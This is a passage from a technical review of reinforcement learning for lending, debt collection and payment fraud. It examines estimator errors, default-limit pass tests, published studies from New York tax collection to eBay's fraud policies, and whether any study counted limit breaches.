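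With hidden reasons included, the estimators undervalued a policy of visiting everyone by $57 per decision, about a fifth of the true value of roughly $270. The doubly robust method's 90% intervals contained the true value in only 2 of 20 runs, compared with 17 or 18 without hidden reasons. Several simple estimators agreed to within about $2, which might have reassured a manager, but their formulas were almost identical in that set-up, so their agreement was not evidence of accuracy. A more flexible model with 15 borrower and loan attributes made nearly the same error.

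The error also changed which policy looked best. The visit policy collected the most cash of the four candidates, before subtracting the cost of the visits. The doubly robust estimate ranked it first in one run out of 40 with hidden reasons and in 19 out of 40 without them. The simulator does not represent any real portfolio, so the one-fifth figure won't carry over to one. For a default limit, the error could easily understate defaults, as with the staff who gave high limits to customers they had good reason to trust.

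### A pass test for a 3% default limit

Suppose the estimate has none of these problems, and only chance remains. A lender's limit is a 3% default rate, and the estimated rate for the new policy is 2.5%. The estimate comes from 1,000 effective cases, meaning that it is as precise as 1,000 equally weighted records. The formula is

effective cases = (Σ ρᵢ)² / Σ ρᵢ²

In the earlier example, where the old policy raised one limit in five, 5,000 records would provide 1,000 effective cases.

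The lender should pass the policy only if a cautious upper estimate is also within the limit. The one-sided 95% upper bound is

2.5% + 1.645 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / 1,000) = 2.5% + 0.8% = 3.3%

The policy fails. With only 25 defaults, this formula slightly understates the upper bound, which is about 3.5% by exact calculation. If the estimate stayed at 2.5%, the lender would need about 2,640 effective cases to lower the upper bound to 3%.

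Even 2,640 cases are fewer than a lender should plan for. If the true default rate is exactly 2.5%, the estimate will be above 2.5% about half the time, so a good policy has only an even chance of passing. It needs about 6,300 cases for an 80% chance. A policy with a true rate of 2% passes far more easily, so training for a stricter threshold helps here too.

The calculation treats the cases as independent, but loans from one calm year share that year's economy, and 2,640 of them provide no evidence about a downturn. The calculation also assumes that the lender tests only one policy. If the lender tests 20 policies that are exactly at the limit, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

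### DECODE: what longer planning adds

A policy can pass such a test and still collect or earn much less than it could. *DECODE* (Prado, de Souza and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark from the same company as JUBILEE, measures this shortfall in another simulated collections problem. A hidden state affects how likely each borrower is to repay, and every contact changes it. The program receives only a noisy reading of that state and decides each month whom to contact, how, and with what discount.

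Prado and colleagues took two programs that predict repayment from past records and let each plan either one month or six months ahead. Scores are percentages of the best value achievable by someone who can see the hidden state. Planning six months ahead instead of one raised the two programs' scores by 16.6 and 15.1 points. Programs with the same planning horizon differed by less than 4 points. A language model read the records and wrote a set of fixed rules, which scored less than a point below the weaker of the two programs when that program planned one month ahead.

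The best program scored 84.4%, leaving a gap of 15.6 points. No real lender could close all of it, because lenders cannot observe the borrower's hidden state. Prado and colleagues replaced parts of the program one at a time to see where the gap came from. Three changes gave the program better information about the borrower's state and made its calculations with that information more exact, but together they lowered the score by 6.3 points. Replacing the learned repayment model with the true one then raised the score by 15.6 points. The better inputs apparently did not suit a repayment model trained on different ones, so a lender that improves one component should retest the whole system.

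They also found that a planner overstated the value of its own plan by about 11% when it chained average monthly repayment probabilities. In an invented example, half of the borrowers have a 20% chance of repaying each month, and the other half never repay. The average chance is 10%, so chaining six months gives 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, who repay. The true figure is half of 1 − 0.8⁶, or 37%. The chained estimate is too high because most borrowers who haven't paid by the third month never will. Chaining average monthly default probabilities would likewise overstate defaults, though that error is on the cautious side. In either case, the lender should not accept the planner's own forecast as a test result.

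Prado and colleagues found the 15-point gain by comparing the programs in a setting they chose because planning ahead matters in it. The programs also received parts of the simulator's rules, such as how quickly repeated contact wears borrowers out. None of the programs was an offline reinforcement learning method that learns long-run values, and none had to respect a risk limit. DECODE therefore tests planning and information, and provides no evidence about whether a policy would keep losses within a budget.

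### Small trials on real customers

A randomised trial fills most of the gaps in old records. The lender sets the probability of each action and therefore knows it, so unrecorded reasons for a decision cannot distort the comparison. A trial can also include applicants whom the old policy would have refused.

In JUBILEE, 8% of eligible decisions were random. Estimates from these decisions alone did not show the large error for field visits, and with hidden reasons switched on, their intervals contained the true value in 36 of 40 runs. But the intervals were about three times as wide. The simulator spread about 59,000 random decisions over 44 combinations of contact and discount, which left only about 1,300 to 1,450 for any one policy, or about half of what the pass test above requires. If the simulator had split them between two policies, each would have had about 29,500. A lender should therefore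 use old records to narrow the choice to one or two policies, then use its random decisions to test those.

The random decisions lowered the simulated staff's score by about 0.5%. For a lender, the main cost is extra defaults, and it can cap that cost exactly. A lender that lends 500 each to 2,640 randomly chosen applicants from just below its usual cut-off can't lose more than 1.32 million in principal, whatever the default rate. If 6% default and it loses 75% of each defaulted loan, it loses about 59,000. A shield can enforce both the per-customer cap and the total cap.

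The cap on loan size also limits what the trial can show. People who repay 500 may not repay 5,000, so a successful trial of small loans supports only a policy of small loans. To test larger amounts, the lender needs further trials and has to wait for the outcomes of each before starting the next.

Some algorithms also come with a guarantee that they will respect a limit while they learn from live decisions. These guarantees differ in how they count breaches. The two-policy lender's overspends and underspends cancel out over each full cycle of training, so a cumulative measure shows no breach, while a measure that counts only the overspends shows a breach of 3 million in every cycle.

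Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, aim for the strictest version, in which no policy that the program tries has an expected cost over the budget. Their algorithm, DOPE+, guarantees this with high probability by overestimating the cost of everything that it has rarely tried:

cautious cost = average recorded cost + margin for noisy costs + margin for unknown transitions

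Both margins shrink as records accumulate, so the program can gradually choose from a wider range of decisions. Until it has enough records, it needs a safe policy to follow. The theory assumes that the lender already has one that is strictly within budget and knows its exact expected cost. The smaller the gap between that cost and the budget, the more reward the program may lose while it learns.

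A lender's existing rules could serve as the safe policy, but the lender doesn't know their expected cost, especially if its records contain no downturn. The theory also assumes that there are few states and actions and that transition probabilities stay the same from one episode to the next, whereas in any economy they change.

Taken literally, the margins are also far too wide to be useful. For a problem with H months and S states, one term in the second margin is roughly 10,000 · H² · S², divided by the number of times the program has taken that action in that state and month. With 12 months and 20 states, the numerator is 576 million. The lender would need at least that many records of that action in a single state and month to bring the term down to 1, the highest cost the theory allows for one step. Until then, the program would keep using the lender's existing rules.

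## What has been measured in lending and debt collection

Evidence about a lending or collection policy can come from live use, estimates based on old records, or a simulator. Only live use shows how real people respond to the policy's decisions, and there are few published examples of it. A well-documented early example comes from tax collection.

### New York's overdue taxes

The New York State Department of Taxation and Finance collects more than $1 billion a year in overdue taxes. In *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012) describe the system the department began using in December 2009 to choose its collection actions. They treated collection as a constrained Markov decision process, with the money collected as the reward. Most of them worked for the department or for IBM, which built the system with the department, so this is the developers'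 own account.

Until then, every debtor in the call centre went through the same steps. Staff phoned first. If that failed, they issued a warrant, which gives the state a legal claim on the debtor's assets, and then a levy, which orders a bank or other third party to hand over money. State law requires a warrant before a levy, so a method that counted only immediate payments would undervalue warrants by ignoring the levies they make possible.

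The new system described each taxpayer with about 200 features, such as total debt, recent payments and the number of known sources of money. It could send a letter, phone, issue a warrant or a levy, take money from wages, arrange a visit, transfer the case to another team or do nothing.

The department estimated how long each action takes, such as 0.14 hours for a phone call, and the system could not plan more work than each office had staff hours for. For example, with 700 hours of call-centre time a day (an invented figure), it could plan at most 5,000 calls. Some types of action also had a maximum number.

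About 300 legal and business rules also limited what it could do to each taxpayer. One forbade a levy without a warrant, and another forbade letters to anyone with an active promise to pay within 30 days. A separate program checked the rules and marked each action as allowed or forbidden for each case, much like the action masking described earlier.

Training repeated three steps.

1. The program divided taxpayers into groups that respond similarly and estimated how much money each action brings in for each group.
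2. A linear program shared out the actions across all taxpayers to maximise the estimated total, within the staffing limits, caps and rules.
3. The program recalculated the value of each action as the immediate payment plus the value of the taxpayer's next state, assuming the allocation from step 2.

*Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2011), a short summary from the same project, explains why the limits belong inside this loop. The value of a warrant depends on whether staff will have time for the levy. If a levy brings in 1,000 but staff can follow up only one warrant in four, the levy adds 250 to the value of a warrant. A system that learned the values first and applied the staffing limit afterwards would issue many warrants that nobody could follow up.

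An earlier system at General Electric used a Markov decision process for late payments on consumer credit, but with a fixed set of customer states. The New York program formed its own groups. One group was taxpayers without a warrant who had at least one source of money that a levy could reach. The program assigned a warrant to 5,103 of them and no action to 152. A levy requires such a source, so Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that the program was planning ahead.

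### What an 8% rise can show

Collections rose by $83 million, or 8.2%, from 2009 to 2010, compared with the usual annual increase of 2% to 4%. Miller and colleagues report no control group, so estimating how much of the increase the system caused requires an assumption about what would have happened without it.

| Growth assumed without the system | Rise credited to the system |
|---|---|
| None | $83 million |
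| 2% | $63 million |
| 4% | $43 million |
| 6%, as in 2009 | $22 million |

Miller and colleagues credit the system with $40 to $50 million. They say a weak 2010 was to be expected because a new scheme for matching debtors to bank accounts had produced a burst of levies in 2009, the economy was recovering slowly, and the call centre was short of staff until October 2010. The department had forecast growth of just 3%, almost all of it from the new system.

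However, the department had doubled its collections between 1995 and 2005 while cutting staff by 30%, so collections grew about 7% a year without this system. A before-and-after comparison can show that collections rose once the system was running, and it makes serious harm to revenue unlikely, but it cannot separate the system's effect from the effects of everything else that changed that year. The projected gain of $120 to $150 million over three years is the first year's estimate multiplied by three.

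The figures for individual actions are more persuasive. The department issued 9% fewer warrants and 3% fewer levies, while revenue per warrant rose by 22% and revenue per levy by 11%. If these figures cover the same actions, total revenue rose by about 11% for warrants and 8% for levies. Dropping the least promising cases would raise revenue per action, but not total revenue. According to Abe and colleagues, 35,000 fewer taxpayers faced these measures. The department could have settled whether the new rules caused these changes by leaving a random tenth of its cases on the old rules for a year.

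Neither account reports how often an action broke a rule or an office ran out of hours. A levy without a warrant should have been impossible as long as the records were correct. The staffing limit was less certain to hold, because it relied on average times and some days bring harder cases. Neither the warrant rule nor the staffing limit restricted an uncertain outcome such as loan defaults.

### Discounts on unpaid debts

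*Reinforcement Learning for Debt Pricing* (2025), a workshop paper, reports a more recent live use at a large financial institution that offers debtors discounts. According to the abstract, the learned policies collected more money than established baselines and gave smaller discounts on average. The abstract does not give amounts or mention any limit on discounts or losses.

The system's reward was a forecast of lifetime value, the total that a case is expected to bring in, so it could learn before all the payments arrived. But if the forecast is too high for debtors who accept a discount and then stop paying their instalments, the system will favour the discounts that attract them. The institution can detect this by comparing each policy's forecasts with the money received under it.

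A bandit program chose the discount policy in live operation. Such a program usually gives more cases to policies that seem to be doing well, which can distort a simple comparison of their averages. Suppose policies A and B are equally good, and each collects 100 per case in a bad month and 200 in a good one. If the program gives B 20 of the 100 cases in the bad month and 80 of the 100 in the good month, and gives A the rest, B averages 180 per case and A averages 120.

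| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in the bad month, at 100 each | 80 | 20 |
| Cases in the good month, at 200 each | 20 | 80 |
| Average collected per case | 120 | 180 |

Policy B looks 50% better only because it handled more cases in the good month. Comparing the policies within each month removes the difference. The direction of the institution's result is encouraging, but its size and reliability are unknown because the abstract does not describe how the institution made its comparison.

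### Loan prices tested on old applications

*Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* made an offline estimate from about 200,000 approved applications for American car loans. The decision was what interest rate to offer each customer, and the records show whether the customer accepted.

The learning method, conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of prices unlike those in the records. A Lagrange multiplier sets how strongly the program avoids these prices, but nothing limits credit risk. The study leaves capital requirements and a maximum portfolio risk to future work.

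The study used a model of customer demand to estimate the profit from each new price. Under the study's main model, the learned policy earned 21% more than the lender's actual prices. A conventional method, which fits a demand model and then picks the most profitable price, earned 34% more. But the comparison favored the conventional method, because the study estimated profit with the same type of demand model that the method used to set prices. Other demand models gave different results.

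| | Learned policy | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with the main demand model | 21% | 34% |
| Range across demand models | 5% to 24% | −7% to 34% |
| Average across demand models | 13% | 12.6% |
| Average change from the lender's prices | under 15% | 24% |

The two methods were about equal on average, but the learned policy's estimated profit depended less on the choice of demand model, probably because the policy stayed closer to the old prices. The evaluation did not model how one price might affect later applications, so it did not test whether treating pricing as a sequence of decisions helps.

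The profit estimates also depend on assumptions about defaults, which were not observed. The records did not include default probabilities, so the researchers inferred them from credit scores using another data set. They also assumed that the lender would lose half the cost of a defaulted loan. If a loan costs 10,000 to fund and earns 800 when repaid, a 4% default probability gives an expected profit of 0.96 × 800 − 0.04 × 5,000 = 568, while an 8% probability gives 336. The learned policy lowered the average interest rate from 6.8% to 5.9%, which leaves less interest income to cover losses if the default probabilities were underestimated.

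### Raising card limits in a simulator

In the Rappi study, Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues trained and tested their policy in a simulator built from the records of 12,258 cardholders in 2021, including 3,290 limit increases. The simulator predicts each customer's average balance over the next three months. Its errors added up to 54% of the actual balances. These errors matter because a limit increase is profitable only if the balance grows enough, as in the earlier example of two customers with the same score.

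In the simulator, the learned policy beat seven simple alternatives, such as raising every limit, raising none, or raising only those of customers with high credit scores. One of the seven was a model that imitated the company's past decisions, which had varied over time. The policy was trained and tested in the same simulator, so it could benefit from simulator errors that would not exist with real cardholders.

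The policy raised the limits of 19% of customers. The rise in provisions was 46% of what raising everyone's limit would have caused. If both figures describe the same set of decisions, the chosen customers required about 2.4 times as much extra provision as the average customer. This may well be profitable, since the policy favoured customers who paid higher interest rates. But a lender that capped the rise in provisions at 30% of what raising everyone's limit would have caused would have had to reject this policy.

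*AI-Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (Bousoulas and Grassitelli, 2025), a study from Advanzia Bank in Luxembourg, simulated German cardholders with weak credit records over 24 months. The cardholders' credit limits started between €100 and €500. At each step, the policy could keep a limit or raise it by up to 40%, to a maximum of €10,000, but could not cut it.

These rules apply to each action, and the policies could choose only actions that follow them, so there were no breaches to count. The rules barely restrict total credit. A limit of €300 can reach €10,000 after eleven increases, and the two learned policies raised the average limit to about €8,400 and €8,800. For every 1,000 customers, the total credit available would rise from about €0.3 million to more than €8 million. Bousoulas and Grassitelli leave constraints on budgets and capital to future work.

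One learner was a Double DQN, which estimates the long-run value of each increase and picks the one with the highest estimate. The other was an actor–critic method, which uses a value estimate to help learn the probability of each action. The baseline was constrained optimisation, which chose all the limits under the same restrictions on cuts, growth and maximum size.

| | Profit over 24 months | Monthly profit after the first year |
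|---|---|---|
| Constrained optimisation | €458,000 | about €31,000 |
| Double DQN | €349,000 | about €24,000 |
| Actor–critic | €312,000 | about €27,000 |

The paper's conclusion reports that the best learner earned over €380,000, more than 85% of the optimum. Neither figure matches the 24-month totals, in which the best learner earned 76% of the optimum. The actor–critic policy reached about 87% of the optimiser's monthly profit, but only after the first year.

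The optimiser also had the simulator's future default probabilities, which no real lender has, so its profit is a useful upper limit but not a realistic comparison. The argument for a learning system is that it can adapt when customers change. Testing that would require a downturn or some other surprise, and Bousoulas and Grassitelli also leave downturn tests to future work.

The actor–critic policy lost an average of about €2,700 a month over the first eleven months. Bousoulas and Grassitelli attribute these losses to exploration. But a finished policy no longer needs to explore, and the months in the comparison appear to measure the age of each account. If they do, the losses would return with every new group of customers.

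The actor–critic method also did much worse on customers it had not trained on, earning about 150 a month compared with about 600 on its training customers. The Double DQN policy earned 0.9 on both groups, the same figure given for leaving every limit unchanged. The policy may therefore have added nothing, but the scales may differ, and a lender would need to check this before using it.

The Double DQN's reward also does a poor job of distinguishing between large losses. To keep training stable, the program replaces a profit r with tanh(r / 2,000), which stays between −1 and 1. A loss of €4,000 then counts as −0.96 and a loss of €40,000 as almost exactly −1, so the learner has hardly any reason to avoid a loss ten times as large. A separate cost with its own limit, measured in euros, would preserve the difference.

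In the conference slides *AI Powered Credit Limit Decisions*, Bousoulas and Grassitelli (2025) propose adding an optimiser after the learner to turn its proposals into credit limits that meet caps on losses and capital. This is the projection method described earlier, and they give no results for it.

### What repeated decisions do to borrowers

The studies so far measure what a policy earns for the lender or collector. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) examines how years of loan decisions change the borrowers. Its simulator has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on American census data. Borrowers gain wealth when they repay. Groups apply more often if they are wealthier or have recently received more approvals.

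The lender tries to maximise profit under a fairness constraint, enforced with a Lagrange multiplier. Palit and colleagues compared two definitions of the constraint, one comparing approval rates for men and women who would repay, and the other comparing the average wealth of the two groups. They tested a standard learner and one that accounts for how its decisions affect later applications. The table gives the second learner's results, averaged over ten runs.

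| Objective | Lender's profit | Wealth gap | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.5 million | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit with equal approval rates | 7.4 million | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Profit with equal average wealth | 4.9 million | 47 | 1.05 |

Requiring equal approval rates made little difference to the wealth gap. The learner met that constraint early, so the multiplier fell to its minimum and the program went back to maximising profit. Men started wealthier and applied more, and they received four times as many loans per person as women.

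Suppose, for example, that 400 men and 100 women apply for loans they would repay, and the lender approves 320 of the men and 80 of the women. Both approval rates are 80%. If later only 25 women who would repay apply and the lender approves 20, the rate for women is still 80%, so the lender meets its constraint even though most of the women have stopped applying.

In the simulation with equal approval rates, the share of women who received a loan in each period peaked at 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%. Under the objectives based on approval rates, between 15% and 26% of each group never received a loan. With the constraint on average wealth, almost everyone received a loan at some point.

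A lender can detect this kind of decline by tracking how many people in each group apply and how many receive a loan, as well as the approval rate. The decline also worsens the selective-labels problem, because a group that stops applying produces no new repayment records. If the lender later wants to serve that group again, it will have to rely on old data.

In five of the six set-ups, the standard learner ended up approving nearly everyone and earned only about 1.1 million. Approving everyone treats both groups equally, but the wealth gap was over 3,000 because men still applied more often.

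The result on equal wealth comes from a simulation that probably makes generous lending look better than it is. Simulated borrowers who default lose no wealth, so a loan can never leave them worse off, whereas real borrowers can face collection costs and damaged credit records. The experiments also keep each person's default probability fixed and set no limit on credit losses.

For a version that tries to raise the lower of the two approval rates, the published average wealth gap is 208, with a standard deviation of 1,329 over ten runs. These figures are impossible if every gap is counted as a positive number, as the definition requires, so gaps in favour of men and gaps in favour of women have apparently cancelled out. The result for equal average wealth looks more reliable, because men's gains were close to women's in nearly every run.

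### Whether anyone counted breaches

| Study | Type of evidence | Limit | Breaches of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | Live, before and after | Staff hours, caps on actions, about 300 rules | Not reported |
| *Reinforcement Learning for Debt Pricing* | Live, compared with baselines | None mentioned in the abstract | None mentioned in the abstract |
| *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* | Offline estimate | None on risk | Nothing to count |
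| Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues | Simulation | None; provisions reduce the reward | Nothing to count |
| Bousoulas and Grassitelli | Simulation | No cuts, rises of at most 40%, a €10,000 maximum | Ruled out by the permitted actions |
| Palit and colleagues | Simulation | Gaps in approval rates or wealth | Measured as the size of the gap |

None of these studies reports how often a learned policy exceeded a loss limit on real loans. DECODE, the debt-collection benchmark, had no risk limit. These studies were not chosen through a systematic search of the lending research from 2025 and 2026, so other researchers may have counted such breaches. Lenders may also have counted them without publishing the results.

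A study that does count breaches must define them carefully. Suppose a lender has a 3% default limit and makes 1,000 loans a month, and defaults are independent. If the policy's true default rate is 2.5%, the observed rate will still exceed the limit in about 13% of monthly groups of loans, and if the true rate is 3.5%, the observed rate will be within the limit in about 22% of them. The study should therefore report an estimate of the underlying default rate, with its margin of error, alongside the number of months over the limit.

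## What has been measured in payments

eBay staff ran the most detailed published tests of learned payment policies, evaluating their company's system on its private records. They also reported that a learned policy broke one of its limits on real payments, which none of the lending studies reported.

### From a precision requirement to a reward

At each of eBay's two checkpoints, one before and one after the card issuer's authorisation, Qu and colleagues require a minimum precision αᵢ. Write TPᵢ for the value of fraud blocked there and FPᵢ for the value of good payments blocked there. The requirement is

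TPᵢ / (TPᵢ + FPᵢ) > αᵢ

Multiplying by the denominator and moving everything to one side gives

(1 − αᵢ) · TPᵢ − αᵢ · FPᵢ > 0

The left-hand side becomes the reward. With an α of 0.6, the reward is 40 for blocking a fraudulent payment of 100, −60 for blocking a good payment of the same size, and 0 for passing either. Training uses REINFORCE, a simple method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

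Qu and colleagues call this step Lagrangian relaxation, but it has no multiplier that moves. A full Lagrangian would keep the business objective and add the requirement at a price λ:

TP − FP + λ · [ (1 − α) · TP − α · FP ]

Under this formula, the policy should block a payment when its fraud probability exceeds (1 + λα) / (2 + λ). With α at 0.6, the cut-off is 0.5 when λ is zero and approaches 0.6 as λ grows. Training would raise λ only as far as the precision limit required. eBay's reward drops the objective, so its cut-off equals α, which is set at 0.6 before training and does not change.

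The fixed reward can be stricter than the precision limit. Suppose payments worth 100,000 have a fraud probability of 0.8, and another 100,000 have one of 0.55. Blocking both groups gives a precision of 67.5%, which meets the 60% requirement, and blocking the second group adds 10,000 to TP − FP. But the best policy under the fixed reward doesn't block the second group, because 0.55 is below 0.6. That policy can't breach the precision limit, at least on the training data, because any policy that did would get a lower reward than blocking nothing.

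The reward does not include the other limit, that the first checkpoint must stop more fraud than the second. Qu and colleagues encourage early blocking by setting α lower at the first checkpoint, but that may not be enough. In the earlier example of a payment of 100, blocking at once was worth 5 and waiting for the issuer's answer was worth 15, even with the lower first cut-off, so a policy that maximises this reward would wait.

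A multiplier μ on the difference TP₁ − TP₂ would correct this. Blocking at once stops 55 of expected fraud early, so it would be worth 5 + 55μ. Waiting stops 45 late, so it would be worth 15 − 45μ. The two values are equal when μ is 0.1. If the policy were stopping too much fraud late, training would raise μ above 0.1, and the policy would start to block such payments early.

### A language model rewrites the reward

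In the 2025 study, a language model wrote new versions of the reward as code. The system trained a new policy with each version, measured its precision, and fed the results back to the language model for the next attempt. This ran for about 60 rounds of ten candidates each.

Training used 2.1 million payments from the first half of September 2023, and the shorter of two tests used 522,105 payments from the second half. The table gives precision by value at three levels of recall, which is the share of fraud by value that the policy blocks. Three open language models were given human-written examples and wrote reward functions, and the last column gives the range of their results.

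| Recall | Production model | Human-written reward | Rewards written by language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66.6% | 69.7% | 73.4% to 73.7% |
| 85% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 69.9% to 71.7% |
| 90% | 51.3% | 55.7% | 55.9% to 58.0% |

The short test contained only 825 fraudulent payments, so a few large ones could change these figures. The study may also have used this test to select the best of some 600 candidates, since the instructions to the language model mention feedback from test data and the study lists no separate set for selection. A longer test, on 6.2 million payments from November 2023 to April 2024, is better evidence, and the learned policies outperformed the production model there too.

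One of the rewritten rewards omits the precision requirement. It adds 1 for each dollar of fraud caught and subtracts 0.006 for each dollar of good payments blocked at the first checkpoint, or 0.0024 at the second. In the original formula, these penalties correspond to a required precision of about 0.6% and 0.24%. The first checkpoint therefore has the stricter requirement, whereas in the human design the second does.

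The policy can still reach a precision of 58% because eBay sets the cut-offs after training. Staff try pairs of cut-offs, one for each checkpoint, on the policy's blocking probabilities until a pair reaches the recall they want. The reward therefore mainly teaches the policy to rank payments by risk, and the limit depends on whoever picks the cut-offs.

### The 2026 test

In their follow-up study, Qu and colleagues trained on about 6 million payments from February 2026. About 3.9 million of these had no fraud label because an older system had blocked them. The researchers used March data to choose the best reward and ran the test from April to July. Separating these periods is an improvement on the 2025 design.

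For approved payments, the reward used the known outcome. For blocked ones, the language model constructed a reward from 14 pieces of evidence, including old and new fraud scores. The winning version relies mainly on the newest score and the type of buyer. For blocked payments, the policy therefore learns to follow a score it already receives as input. Qu and colleagues warn that this can carry over the old system's bias where the newest models cannot detect that system's reasons for blocking.

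The paper argues that a reward written as code can be audited. This is true, but an auditor has to work through the arithmetic. For established buyers, the code sets a blocking threshold of 0.70, but it also adds a flat bonus of 0.5 for blocking at the first checkpoint, to encourage early blocking. If the score is the same at both checkpoints, the bonus makes blocking worthwhile from a score of about 0.52.

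The last line of the code also multiplies every reward by the payment's value, then limits the result to between −2 and 2. Unless another part of the program scales those values down first, the learner receives the same penalty for wrongly blocking a payment of 10 as for wrongly blocking one of 10,000. Bousoulas and Grassitelli's credit-limit learner had much the same problem with large losses.

The table gives the results over all four months. "Earlier policy" means a policy that learned only from approved payments, as in 2025.

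| Recall | Production model | Earlier policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 47.09% | 50.41% | 55.15% |
| 85% | 39.95% | 44.00% | 46.36% |
| 90% | 29.91% | 32.95% | 35.92% |

At 80% recall, $800,000 of every $1 million in fraud is blocked. The new policy would also block about $650,000 in good payments, compared with about $900,000 for the production model. If the comparison is fair, honest customers would have far fewer dollars in payments blocked.

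There are three reasons to doubt that the gain over the production score comes from reinforcement learning. First, the production figure uses an older score at the first checkpoint alone, while the policies receive the newest scores and assess the payment again after the issuer's check. Second, a pair of ordinary classifiers with well-chosen cut-offs might have achieved much of the gain, but neither study tested one. Third, measuring precision requires fraud labels, so the test can cover only payments that eBay's existing system let through. If the production score helped the system block 60 of 100 frauds, those 60 are missing from the test, and the score is judged on the 40 that got past. Comparing the two learned policies avoids most of these problems, since they received the same scores.

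Below 50% precision, a policy blocks more legitimate value than fraudulent value, so TP − FP is negative. By eBay's stated objective, every policy in the table would do worse at 85% or 90% recall than if it blocked nothing. A firm might still choose one of these recall levels, for example to stay within a fraud limit set outside the firm.

### More fraud stopped late than early

At 90% recall, the earlier policy stopped only 12.5% of its blocked fraud before authorisation. The limit asked for more than half.

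| Recall | Earlier policy: share stopped early | New policy: share stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | More than 50% | 67.1% |
| 85% | 81.6% | 94.8% |
| 90% | 12.5% | 64.8% |

For every $1 million of fraud, the earlier policy would stop about $112,000 at the first checkpoint and $788,000 at the second. That $788,000 in attempted fraud would reach the issuer, which the limit was meant to prevent. In the 2025 test, the policy with the human-written reward had stopped roughly 10 to 15 times as much fraud at the first checkpoint as at the second, so good results from one period and one reward did not generalize.

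Precision did not reveal the problem, because the earlier policy still beat the production model by 3 points at 90% recall. Judged only on precision and recall, it would have looked like an improvement. Qu and colleagues explain that the reward encourages early blocking on average over the training data, but nothing enforces it at the cut-offs that staff choose later.

The problem is easy to fix on past data. When staff search for a pair of cut-offs, they can discard every pair that stops half or less of the blocked fraud early, then choose the most precise of the rest. If no pair remains, the policy can't reach the target recall within the limit. The drop in precision would also show the limit's effect. Qu and colleagues conclude that precision and early blocking do not appear to conflict in this test, but they also attribute the earlier policy's precision at high recall to its late blocking.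 Repeating the search with the limit in place would help show whether the two conflict.

### Where the months disagree with the total

The next table gives the new policy's lead in percentage points of precision. A minus sign means that it was behind.

| Compared with | Recall | April | May | June | July | All four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier policy | 80% | +2.80 | +1.00 | +1.91 | +4.77 | +4.74 |
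| Earlier policy | 85% | +2.83 | −5.28 | −1.15 | +4.97 | +2.36 |
| Earlier policy | 90% | −2.08 | −1.36 | −7.23 | +3.81 | +2.97 |
| Production model | 80% | +0.99 | +3.51 | +1.43 | −0.62 | +8.06 |
| Production model | 85% | +7.08 | +1.68 | +3.46 | +1.32 | +6.41 |
| Production model | 90% | +9.54 | +4.54 | +3.53 | +6.06 | +6.01 |

At 90% recall, the new policy did worse than the earlier policy in three of four months but better overall. At 80% recall, the new policy's overall lead over the production model was more than twice its largest monthly lead.

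This is probably because each monthly figure uses cut-offs chosen for that month, while the overall figure uses one set of cut-offs for the whole period. Suppose two models perform equally well within each of two months. Each month has 100 units of fraud, and with a cut-off chosen for that month, either model catches 80 and blocks 80 units of good payments, for a precision of 50%. A given score from the first model indicates the same fraud risk in both months, so a common cut-off also gives 50%. The second model's scores drift. With a common cut-off, it catches 95 units of fraud in the first month while blocking 250 of good payments, and catches 65 in the second while blocking 30. Over both months it catches 160 of the 200 units of fraud, the same as the first model, but its precision is 36%.

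If that is what happened at eBay, the new policy's overall lead reflects steadier scores. Steadier scores would be useful because a firm running a live system can't choose June's cut-offs from June's chargebacks. But Qu and colleagues do not test this explanation, and they give no margins of error. They trained each policy three times and found that the exact results varied, so a lead of one or two points could be noise.

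The change in the production model's results from April to May was far larger than any of these leads. At 80% recall, its precision fell from 61.27% to 19.27%. For each dollar of fraud stopped, it would have blocked about $0.63 of good payments in April and $4.19 in May. A firm that held recall steady would have broken almost any sensible precision limit within a month, without changing its policy.

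Fraudsters also respond to what a system blocks, and a test on past payments can't include that response. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the fraudster as the decision-maker, who chooses a card, a device, an amount and a waiting time, and sees whether the payment succeeded before trying again. Developers could train a blocking policy against such a model before release, although the study does not train one.

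Both eBay studies are offline tests. The 2025 study reports that the policy returns decisions in under 50 milliseconds in production, but neither study reports how much fraud occurred or how many customers were wrongly blocked in live use.

### Earlier work on fraud, declines and alerts

Vimal, Kayathwal and colleagues at Mastercard (2021) balanced fraud against declined payments by adding two rewards together in *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Payment Fraud*. The first uses the logarithm of the payment amount. Approving a good payment earns 2% of that logarithm, which represents the bank's fee, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full logarithm. The second is a weighted average that falls as the fraud rate or the decline rate over the last 4,000 payments rises.

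Neither the fraud rate nor the share of good payments declined has a cap, and exceeding any particular level lowers the balance reward only slightly. With equal weights and 2% of good payments declined, doubling the fraud rate from 2% to 4% lowers the reward by about 1%. The logarithm also weakens the effect of large losses, so a fraud of 10,000 counts only twice as much as a fraud of 100.

The experiment used 590,540 online payments from a public data set, with the last fifth serving as the test. Staff could shift the balance with a setting called β.

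| Method | Payments approved | Fraud among approved payments |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, β = 0.5 | 97.5% | 2.29% |
| Learned policy, β = 1 | 96.8% | 2.22% |
| Learned policy, β = 3 | 96.0% | 2.13% |
| XGBoost, a standard classifier | 97.5% | 2.03% |

The classifier let through less fraud than any version of the learned policy and approved at least as many payments. If the limit had been 2%, a user's only option would have been to keep raising β, retraining, and checking whether the new policy met the limit.

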